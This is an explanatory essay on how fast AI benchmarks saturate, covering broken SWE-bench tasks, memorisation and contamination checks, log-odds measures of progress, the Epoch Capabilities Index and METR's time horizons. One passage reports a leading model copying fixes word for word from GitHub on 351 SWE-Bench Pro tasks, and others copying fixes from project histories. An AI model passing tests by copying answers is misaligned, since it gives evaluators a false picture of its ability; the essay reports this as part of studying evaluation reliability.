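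The best score on the public set was 80.3% at the time of OpenAI's audit. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the ceiling is 70%, the model must have passed broken tasks equal to at least 10.3% of the benchmark, or about a third of them. That share is too high, because OpenAI's total includes tasks whose tests are too loose. The engineers gave this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents for 4.1%. Excluding those tasks leaves 23% to 25% of the benchmark that might reject correct work, which raises the ceiling to 75% to 77%. A model that passed every other task would then need to pass only 15% to 20% of these to score 80.3%. Both estimates are minimums, since a model that failed some sound tasks must have passed more of the ones that might reject correct work.

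The repaired version gives a better idea of what the models could already do. Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on its 642 tasks, failing four. To repair a task, they usually added the missing requirement to the instructions, and they never changed a test to match the instructions. A second engineer who had not seen the original solution then had to solve the task from the new instructions. One task was to list the applications on a Mac. The test required the name "Sample", but the instructions led models to report "Sample.app". No system had solved this task before the repair, and all five that Dan and colleagues tried solved it afterwards.

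### How models pass broken tasks

Some models have memorized answers to benchmark tasks. One SWE-bench Verified task from Django has tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and the model decided to include it. An experienced Django developer might know this too, but the task was meant to test the ability to fix the code rather than knowledge of the project's later history.

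Models can also guess hidden requirements. When Aggarwal and Hu checked sound tasks, they found four whose tests required one arbitrary choice, such as an exact error message or a fixed order for a list. Nearly all the leading systems still made that choice. Programming has many conventions, so a model trained on a lot of code will often choose what the original programmer chose. Aggarwal and Hu do not settle how much is guessing and how much is memory. To separate the two, they suggest asking models to state the hidden requirements with and without access to the code, and comparing models released at different times.

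Loose tests let incomplete work pass. One Pro task asks for a new cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but its tests check only what happens when something goes wrong. Dan and colleagues point out that a function that never returns any data would pass. Such gaps are common. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes an automated method for writing harder tests. On 50.2% of Verified tasks and 64.7% of a sample of 150 Pro tasks, the new tests rejected at least one solution that had passed before. Average scores fell by 14.6 points on Verified and 16.5 on Pro, though the true effect could be smaller because some of the new tests may be too strict. The drop on Verified is about as large as the 12 points that top systems may lose to over-strict tests, so a total score can be about right even when many individual grades are wrong.

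Agents with internet access can copy published solutions. While repairing Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of these, so it evidently could solve two thirds of the copied tasks without help. The 114 it lost account for almost 16 points. Dan and colleagues also cite another repaired version of Pro. After its makers blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models were copying fixes from the projects' histories, The Decoder reports.

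### Detecting contamination

Testers can detect copying during a test by reading the record it leaves, but there is no such record when the solution was in the model's training data, and every method of detecting that has gaps.

The most direct way to check for leaked solutions is to get the model to recite them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each Verified task. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. Given a fragment of the issue about Django's login function, GPT-5.2 produced the two lines that programmers had added. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number. Recitation is strong evidence that a model has seen a task, but a poor measure of how much that helped it. The model might have solved the task anyway, and another model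 may benefit from what it has seen without being able to recite it.

The same method found fewer and milder cases on Pro, and no complete fix, which was one reason OpenAI recommended Pro. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since added footnotes about signs of memorisation to their own Pro scores. Ganhotra also complains that OpenAI published its findings on the two benchmarks without saying which tasks were broken, so outsiders cannot recalculate old scores.

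A model that knows its subject should disagree with a wrong answer key, so a high score on questions with wrong keys suggests that it has memorised them. Gema and colleagues found that in formal logic and professional law, models did as well or better on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. The logic result is stronger evidence of memorisation, because many of the keys there are wrong. The faulty law questions often don't say which country's law applies, and a model that assumes US law will usually get the expected answer without having memorised it.

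Other researchers look for overlap between a benchmark and text that models may have trained on. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags 45% of MMLU questions as contaminated and finds that these are easier for models than the rest. Ganhotra reports that Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) found gaps of 32% to 62.5% on two older coding benchmarks between scores on the problems most and least similar to training data. Both results are consistent with memorisation, but they could also arise because standard problems appear more often online and are easier for everyone.

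A fresh test set avoids that difficulty if it matches the old one. Researchers write new questions of the same kind and check whether scores fall. LiveCodeBench does something similar by dating its programming problems, so that testers can use those published after a model's training ended. But scores may fall only because the new questions are harder, or hold up only because they are easier. A published set also stays fresh only until developers train the next generation of models.

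Private test sets stay free of leaks for longer, but fewer people can check them for mistakes. Most of FrontierMath's problems are unpublished. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of problems. If a third of the old problems were impossible to get right, the best score of 40.7% at the end of 2025 would have been about 61% on the sound ones. Part of any rise between the two versions therefore comes from better questions, which makes progress in 2026 look faster than it was and earlier progress look slower.

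### Gains on tests that could not have leaked

Models have also improved quickly on problems that had not been published when the models were trained. Contamination cannot explain those gains, so they are a good argument for trusting the trend despite these objections.

The best evidence comes from mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, and Epoch AI points out that in 2025 its official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that in June 2026 the best model got six or seven of ten new research problems basically right. Ten problems are too few for a precise score, but models that could only repeat what they had read would have got close to none right. Claude Fable 5's 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI has also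 built a test from problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so there are no solutions to leak.

The evidence on programming is weaker. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a newer test from the company Datacurve, the leading systems' scores did not collapse. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. *TestJack* (2026) found ambiguous instructions in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, but most passing solutions ignored the ambiguous requirement, so this probably does little to lower the ceiling. The 99.4% on the repaired version of Pro was obtained with the internet blocked, which rules out copying during the test. The models could still have memorized the solutions, because the projects and their fixes were public before the models were trained, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge.

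The reply is therefore a good argument against the idea that fast saturation is mostly an illusion, but a much weaker defence of any particular score on an old public benchmark. Success on new mathematics problems cannot show how much of Fable 5's 93.9% on Verified came from memory, and the best uncontaminated evidence is in a field where answers are unusually easy to check. Private coding tests would help, but the ones that companies report are hard to use. Ganhotra cites an internal OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-5.4 scored 68.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. OpenAI has not disclosed the tasks or how it vetted them, so nobody outside the company can estimate the benchmark's ceiling.

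## Calculating the speed of saturation

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by six points in six months. Most of this sevenfold difference in points gained per month disappears with a better measure of speed and a fairer score ceiling.

### Three measures of speed

The simplest measure is the time from a benchmark's release until the best score passes a threshold such as 80%. This took about 30 months on MMLU, 13 on GPQA Diamond, 16 on SWE-bench Verified and eight on SWE-Bench Pro. These times depend on how well models scored at the start and on the choice of threshold. On GPQA Diamond, the best score passed 75% after ten months, 80% after 13 and 90% after about 25.

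Percentage points per month account for the starting score but give every point equal weight. A rise from 50% to 55% counts the same as a rise from 94% to 99%, although the second removes five sixths of the remaining errors. Scores also can't pass 100%, so gains in points must slow near the top even if the models keep improving steadily.

Log-odds stretch out the scale near 0% and 100%. For a score s,

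log-odds = ln[s / (1 − s)]

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. The speed is the change in log-odds divided by the number of months. At a speed of 0.69, the odds of solving a task double every month.

OpenAI reported in its audit that scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, which raised the log-odds from −1.19 to 1.41. The log-odds increased by 2.60 in eight months, or 0.32 a month, so the odds doubled about every two months. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, which raised the log-odds from 1.09 to 1.44, or only 0.06 a month. At that rate, the odds take about a year to double.

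### Correcting for guessing and for the ceiling

These calculations assume that a model with no skill scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. On many benchmarks, neither is true. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a simple correction for one of its benchmarks. If b is the score from guessing and c is the ceiling,

adjusted score = (s − b) / (c − b)

The log-odds of the adjusted score are then

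ln[(s − b) / (c − s)]

With four answer options, b is 25%. GPT-4 scored 38.8% on GPQA Diamond in November 2023, which adjusts to 18.4%. Ten months later, o1 scored 77.3%, which adjusts to 69.7%. The correction raises the calculated speed from 0.17 to 0.23 log-odds a month, because guessing had inflated GPT-4's score more than o1's. The correction is imperfect, since a model that can rule out two wrong options guesses right half the time.

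The ceiling matters more on SWE-bench Verified. If no model can pass the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers judged flawed, the ceiling is 83.6%. The adjusted log-odds then rise from ln(74.9/8.7), or 2.15, to ln(80.9/2.7), or 3.40. This is an increase of 0.21 a month, more than three times the uncorrected speed.

SWE-bench Verified's first year is a fairer comparison than SWE-Bench Pro. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the best score on Verified rose from 33.2% to 74.9%, a speed of 0.15 log-odds a month. The speed fell to 0.06 in the next six months. Measuring scores against a ceiling of 83.6% instead of 100% gives a speed of 0.21 in both periods, with no slowdown.

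The table applies the same calculation to other benchmarks. The adjusted speeds use ceilings of about 96% for MMLU, 97% for GPQA Diamond, 83.6% for SWE-bench Verified and 80% for Humanity's Last Exam. For FrontierMath, the starting score has a ceiling of two thirds because a review found fatal errors in about a third of the old problems. The final score comes from the corrected version and has a ceiling of 100%.

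| Benchmark and period | Best score | Points per month | Log-odds per month | Adjusted log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 2020 to September 2024 | 43.9% to 92.3% | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| GPQA Diamond, November 2023 to September 2024 | 38.8% to 77.3% | 3.9 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| GPQA Diamond, September 2024 to December 2025 | 77.3% to 93.2% | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2024 to August 2025 | 33.2% to 74.9% | 3.5 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
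| SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 to February 2026 | 74.9% to 80.9% | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, eight months to mid-2026 | 23.3% to 80.3% | 7.1 | 0.32 | Not defined |
| Humanity's Last Exam without tools, early 2025 to September 2026 | 8% to 60.9% | 2.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, December 2025 to June 2026 | 18.8% to 88% | 11.5 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

In three of these rows, scores rose by about one point a month, but the adjusted speeds range from 0.08 to 0.21. On GPQA Diamond, the speed roughly halved after o1 even with both corrections, so a low ceiling doesn't explain every slowdown.

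An error in the estimated ceiling can change the corrected speed considerably. For the last six months of SWE-bench Verified, a ceiling of 90% gives a speed of 0.10 log-odds a month, and a ceiling of 82% gives 0.32. The corrected speed is also sensitive to small changes in the score. If the best model had solved five more of the 500 tasks, the corrected speed would have been 0.29 instead of 0.21, while the uncorrected speed would barely have changed.

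The correction also assumes that models fail every flawed task, but OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 flawed tasks that were nearly impossible. If the best models at the start and end of the six months had each passed 31 flawed tasks, their scores on the sound tasks would have been lower, with more room to rise, and the speed would have been about 0.10. If GPT-4o had passed none of the flawed tasks a year earlier, the speed in Verified's first year would have been about 0.16. On those assumptions, the low ceiling explains some but not all of the slowdown.

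The formula stops working when a score is above the ceiling, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. For example, a score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro exceeds the 70% ceiling implied by OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Claude Fable 5's 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified causes the same problem. In such cases, removing the flawed tasks and recalculating the old scores is better.

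Even without a ceiling problem, a speed has a margin of error. The standard error of a score's log-odds is about 1/√[ns(1 − s)], where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. Verified's uncorrected speed over its last six months is 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.03 if the errors in the two scores are independent. For SWE-Bench Pro, the speed is 0.32, with a standard error of 0.02. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

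### The saturation index

The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues measures how well a benchmark can still separate the best models at a single point in time, which the speed of score increases doesn't show. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by its standard error. The full formula calculates that error using an effective number of questions, m = n^α, in place of the actual number, n. The default α is 0.5, which makes m the square root of n. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary standard error.

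Suppose the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best 91% on a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. With the default, m is about 14 and the standard error is 9.9 points, so the three-point gap is 0.30 standard errors and the index is 0.91. With the ordinary standard error of 2.6 points, the gap is 1.14 standard errors and the index is 0.28.

Akhtar and colleagues call values of 0.9 or above very high saturation and values from 0.01 to 0.3 low. The same scores can fall into either category, depending on which standard error is used. If the best score is 94%, the fifth-best model would have to be about 6.5 points behind for the benchmark not to be labelled "high". With the ordinary standard error, a gap of 1.5 points would be enough.

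In the study, 29 benchmarks had high saturation, including 14 in the very high category. Both counts would be smaller with the ordinary standard error.

In the same study, 42.9% of benchmarks less than 24 months old were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group and 0.60 for the oldest. This trend was not statistically significant, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together.

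The other consistent predictor was the number of questions. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula itself depends on test size. If the best and fifth-best models scored 94% and 91% on a test as large as MMLU, the default index would be 0.44, compared with 0.91 on a test the size of GPQA Diamond. A larger test does separate close scores better, but its lower index doesn't show that models take longer to master it.

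Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test questions private gave no measurable protection against saturation. In slides for the 2026 conference where they presented the study, they made the stronger claim that private test sets have "no protective effect". The study included only four private benchmarks, which is too few to support that claim. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true saturation rate would run from about 7% to 93%.

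Benchmark age complicates several of the other comparisons. English-only benchmarks were more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Expert-written benchmarks looked less saturated than others of a similar age. GPQA's long useful life fits that pattern, although the study can't show that expert authorship was the cause.

### Do benchmarks saturate faster than they used to?

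The host of Epoch AI's podcast says that most benchmarks now saturate within months, and that very good ones might last a year or two. Complaints about fast saturation are older than ChatGPT. For *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks of how well AI systems handled images or language. They found that scores on a large fraction of them had quickly levelled off, especially in the years just before the study.

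Ott and colleagues grouped 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. Of these, 460 grew fairly steadily, 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before a sudden jump. A curve can level off because scores have reached the ceiling, the technology has stalled or researchers have lost interest, and its shape alone cannot show which. Since 241 curves jumped after a long flat period, a benchmark whose scores have been flat for a while may not be finished.

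These curves came from only 654 of the 3,765 benchmarks, because Ott and colleagues required at least five record scores spread over at least a year. That rule excluded benchmarks that AI systems mastered within months and the many that hardly anyone used. Ott and colleagues also estimated from a sample of papers that the database contained only about a third of all published record scores.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026), a summary of research on 52 reasoning benchmarks, reports that models had passed 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024, which leaves only two older ones. Few of the benchmarks lasted more than two years before a model passed 80%. This is consistent with benchmarks saturating faster than before, but a constant lifetime of about 18 months would produce the same pattern. According to the original 2025 paper, it is generally unknown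 whether better models or contamination caused the saturation.

Averaging the lifetimes of only the saturated benchmarks by year of release creates a false trend. Suppose that benchmarks have always lasted between one and four years, with every length in that range equally likely. By December 2026, all of those released in 2020 would be saturated, after an average of 2.5 years. Only about a third of those released in January 2025 would be saturated, after an average of about 1.5 years. The average lifetime would appear to have fallen by a year, even though lifetimes had not changed. A fair calculation has to include unsaturated benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, and treat the current age of each as its minimum lifetime.

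#### How makers choose tasks

A benchmark's lifetime also depends on how far its difficulty exceeds current models' abilities. If models improve at a constant rate, tasks slightly beyond their reach will last a few months and much harder ones will last years. Makers have good reason to aim just beyond the best models, since a test on which every model scores zero can't rank them. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI recommends trying a few sample tasks on current models before building the rest, and changing plans if the models already solve them.

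Choosing tasks that models fail also makes early progress look faster than it is. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right, and the benchmark's makers keep the roughly 700 it gets wrong on one attempt. Its score on the new benchmark is 0%, but if it tries the same questions again, it will get about 30% right without having improved. Real questions vary more in difficulty, but a benchmark built this way will usually have some easy gains soon after release.

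Benchmark makers can also set the difficulty too low by accident. Tom Adamczewski meant MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, to be very hard. By the time of the podcast, before MirrorCode's release, models could already solve many of the tasks created early in the project. Those tasks were hard when Adamczewski designed them, but their lifetime measured from release would be zero. Unlike the other selection effects, this is some evidence of fast progress, because a professional benchmark builder had tried to allow for improvement and underestimated it.

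#### Which benchmarks become famous

People mostly hear about benchmarks on which models have made progress. About half of the benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected had results from fewer than three points in time. Among language datasets that first appeared in their data in 2018, the most popular 22% featured in as many papers as all the others combined. Akhtar and colleagues mostly chose benchmarks that had appeared in at least five reports from AI developers. This is a sensible way to find important benchmarks, but it favours those that stayed useful through several generations of models.

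News coverage of a benchmark also tends to end once its scores level off. CAIS, for example, switched its public dashboard from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro as developers moved to the newer benchmark. People who follow the news see a series of steep rises, but rarely the long flat periods before or after them.

#### What the speeds show

The adjusted speeds in the table avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on when a benchmark crossed a threshold. They were about 0.08 log-odds a month on MMLU and between 0.13 and 0.24 on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam, so progress on the later benchmarks was roughly two to three times as fast. Progress did not clearly accelerate across those three. It was faster in GPQA Diamond's first ten months, which ended in September 2024, than it has been since on SWE-bench Verified or Humanity's Last Exam.

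Copied solutions may have inflated SWE-Bench Pro's speed of 0.32, which looks like an acceleration. One leading model lost solved tasks worth almost 16 points when testers blocked its access to GitHub. If the record of 80.3% were too high by the same amount, the speed would be about 0.22, close to Verified's. But broken tasks lower the score, so the true speed could also be higher.

The result for FrontierMath Tier 4 is harder to dismiss. Its adjusted speed of 0.49 is about twice the highest figure for the other benchmarks, even after correcting for faulty problems in the old version. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this speed, because most of FrontierMath's problems are unpublished.

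Epoch AI fitted trends to four measures of AI capability up to early 2026 and found that three had sped up since 2023. The best fit was a jump when reasoning models appeared in 2024, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of earlier models. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of programming tasks on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also checked that frequent releases weren't creating the effect, since a company that launches many small upgrades can appear to improve faster than one that launches a single large one.

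The three measures that sped up are mainly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models on the results. There is good evidence that progress in those fields is faster than it was before 2024, and in mathematics it seems to have sped up again in 2026. There is much less evidence that benchmark lifetimes in general are still getting shorter.

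Comparing speeds across benchmarks also assumes that one unit of log-odds represents the same improvement on each of them, which log-odds can't test. A small improvement can take a model from failing most tasks on a benchmark to solving most of them if the tasks are about equally hard, but the same improvement raises the score only a little if they range from trivial to nearly impossible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this problem by putting different benchmarks on one scale, using models that took several of the same tests.

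## Placing different benchmarks on one scale of capability

A model that scores 40% on a hard benchmark may be better than one that scores 90% on an easy benchmark, but we can't tell from the two scores alone. Epoch AI combines dozens of old and new benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, using results from models tested on more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method.

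### How the index works

The method is similar to item response theory. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes this as a family of models that relate traits nobody can observe directly, such as knowledge, to the answers people give. The index applies the idea to whole benchmarks:

score = σ[a(C − D)], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The log-odds of a model's score on a benchmark are a(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty therefore scores 50%.

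The slope is steep if a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard and shallow if their difficulty varies widely.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the easy one, an old model scores 50% and a newer model scores 95%, which puts the newer model 3 units ahead. On the hard one, the newer model scores 12% and the latest model scores 73%, another 3 units ahead. The latest model is therefore 6 units above the old one, even though they have no benchmark in common. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the method needs several models with scores on both benchmarks. If the gap in log-odds between two models is twice as large on one benchmark as on another, the first benchmark's slope is twice as steep.

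The paper estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It leaves out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since those models do little to connect the tests. The method does not use release dates, so it does not force capability to rise steadily over time.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. The predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

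Only differences between scores are therefore meaningful. A score of 150 means nothing by itself, and GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A gain of 10 points should add the same amount to a model's log-odds on a given benchmark anywhere on the scale, but the model's usefulness to an employer need not rise in proportion.

A model's value can also change after release, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Astra's value as 166, but by late October *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put it at 169. Small gaps between models therefore deserve little weight. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version of its statistical model, which Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

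### Why some benchmarks saturate faster than others

The formula shows how long a benchmark should take to saturate. A model scores 10% when a(C − D) = −ln 9, and 90% when a(C − D) = ln 9. To get from one to the other, capability has to rise by 2 ln 9 / a, or about 4.4/a points. If the best models gain r points a year, then

time from 10% to 90% = 2 ln 9 / (a r) years

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the top score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.3 rises from 10% to 90% in about one year, while a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 takes about three years. AI is progressing equally fast in both cases, and the first benchmark saturates sooner only because its tasks are more alike in difficulty.

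Slopes of real benchmarks differ by this much or almost this much. Epoch AI has published models' scores on three mathematics benchmarks alongside the same models' values on an earlier version of the index. The estimates below use only two models per benchmark, so they are rough.

| Benchmark | Lower score (index value) | Higher score (index value) | Slope | Years from 10% to 90% at 14 points a year |
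|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | Llama 2 7B, 17% (98.4) | GPT-4, 92% (125.7) | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| OTIS Mock AIME, competition problems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7% (130.0) | o3, 84% (144.3) | 0.30 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath, first three tiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3% (139.2) | GPT-5, 27% (149.6) | 0.24 | 1.3 |

The FrontierMath estimate is the least reliable, because no model in the data had solved more than 27% of the problems. GPT-5 nano had the same index value as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but scored 7%. Using GPT-5 nano as the lower point cuts the slope to 0.15 and raises the saturation time to about two years. It is hard to predict when a benchmark will saturate while all the models still have low scores.

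Each speed in log-odds per month calculated earlier equals the benchmark's slope multiplied by the yearly rate of progress, divided by 12. On SWE-bench Verified, the adjusted speed of 0.21 a month fits progress of 14 points a year and a slope of 0.18. At the same rate of progress, FrontierMath Tier 4's speed of 0.49 would need a slope of 0.42, which is steeper than any in the table. With a slope of 0.21, the models would have to be gaining 28 points a year in mathematics. The speed alone isn't enough to tell whether the slope is steeper or progress in mathematics is faster.

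MMLU scores probably also rose slowly because the questions vary widely in difficulty, which should give the benchmark a shallow slope. Comparing MMLU's time to saturation with that of a newer benchmark of more uniform difficulty will therefore overstate how much AI progress has sped up. The index avoids this error by estimating each benchmark's slope separately.

### How fast capability has risen

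In data up to late 2025, the most capable models gained 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the published index, so the trend is about 13 index points a year.

The researchers also tested whether the growth rate had changed. The best fit had a break in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after, or roughly 8 and 16 points. This is weak evidence on its own, because the 1.95-fold increase fell just short of their twofold threshold for detecting acceleration, and the same procedure found acceleration an average of 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. The evidence is stronger when combined with Epoch AI's later analysis, in which growth in three of four capability measures had sped up since 2023.

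Progress may have sped up again in 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this is above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. The record is 24 points above the score of GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier, an average gain of about 19 points a year. At 14 points a year, the best model would have scored about 167 or 168.

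METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a larger acceleration. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to AI research probably explains most of the difference. Anthropic's progress on the index has also about doubled. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check much of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

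Growth in the overall record sped up from about 14 to 19 points a year, an increase within METR's range but well short of a doubling. The period measured ends on a new record, which makes recent progress look a little faster than it would have a month before the release.

### How much one number captures

The index is useful largely because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. In the paper's tests, scores predicted from each model's single capability value explained an average of 71% of the variation between models' actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

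This general factor is a reason to take benchmarks seriously. If each test measured only the narrow skill needed to pass it, we would have no reason to expect results on science questions, competition mathematics and bug fixing to rise together. But the factor describes performance on benchmarks, and the ones in the index lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so it can't show that the same ability carries over to work that no benchmark covers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the two models at the top of the index met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

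The remaining variation follows a pattern. Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found that two factors explain most of the differences in scores. The first is close to the index. The second combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics, and Burnham called it "Claudiness" because this profile is common among Anthropic's Claude models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

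Individual scores can be far from the curve. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning and o3-mini at its medium setting both have an index value of 138.6, but on the OTIS competition problems Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40% and o3-mini scored 64%.

Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. They use the same units as the general index, so a model with a mathematics value of 170 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general value of 170. When Lee compared the leading models, Astra had the highest general value, 166, and a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering values equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year.

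A forecast for an occupation should therefore start from the closest specialist index, if there is one. Astra's record in mathematics would mislead a software company choosing a model, and perhaps a programmer estimating when AI will be able to do more of the job. Even specialist values can be based on little data. Epoch AI requires a model to have scored between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in a field, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some cybersecurity values come from only a few tests.

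### METR's time horizon

METR uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed 50% of the time.

To measure it, METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times. Each model then gets six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

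chance of success = σ[b(ln H − ln t)]

Here t is the human time, b is the steepness of the curve and H is the time horizon. The index uses the same kind of curve, but here difficulty is measured by timing people instead of comparing AI models' scores.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5's horizon was originally estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

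The longest horizon grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses an enlarged set of 228 tasks, puts the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

Even people close to the work underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast "much too conservative" but cautioned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

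The interval is so wide because there were few tasks that Opus 4.6 always failed, which made its limit hard to locate. It had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours at least once. METR (2026) acknowledged in February that even the enlarged task set was "now nearly saturated", and in May it added a warning to its results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

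The index gives a rough estimate of how far the newest models have moved beyond that limit. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of about five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. On the enlarged task set, GPT-5 has an index value of 150 and a horizon of 214 minutes. A horizon of sixteen hours is a little over two doublings longer than GPT-5's, which corresponds to an index value of about 161. All the leading models of October 2026 are above that. By the same relationship, Claude Fable 5.2's value of 174 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 hours, but this is an extrapolation from much weaker models.

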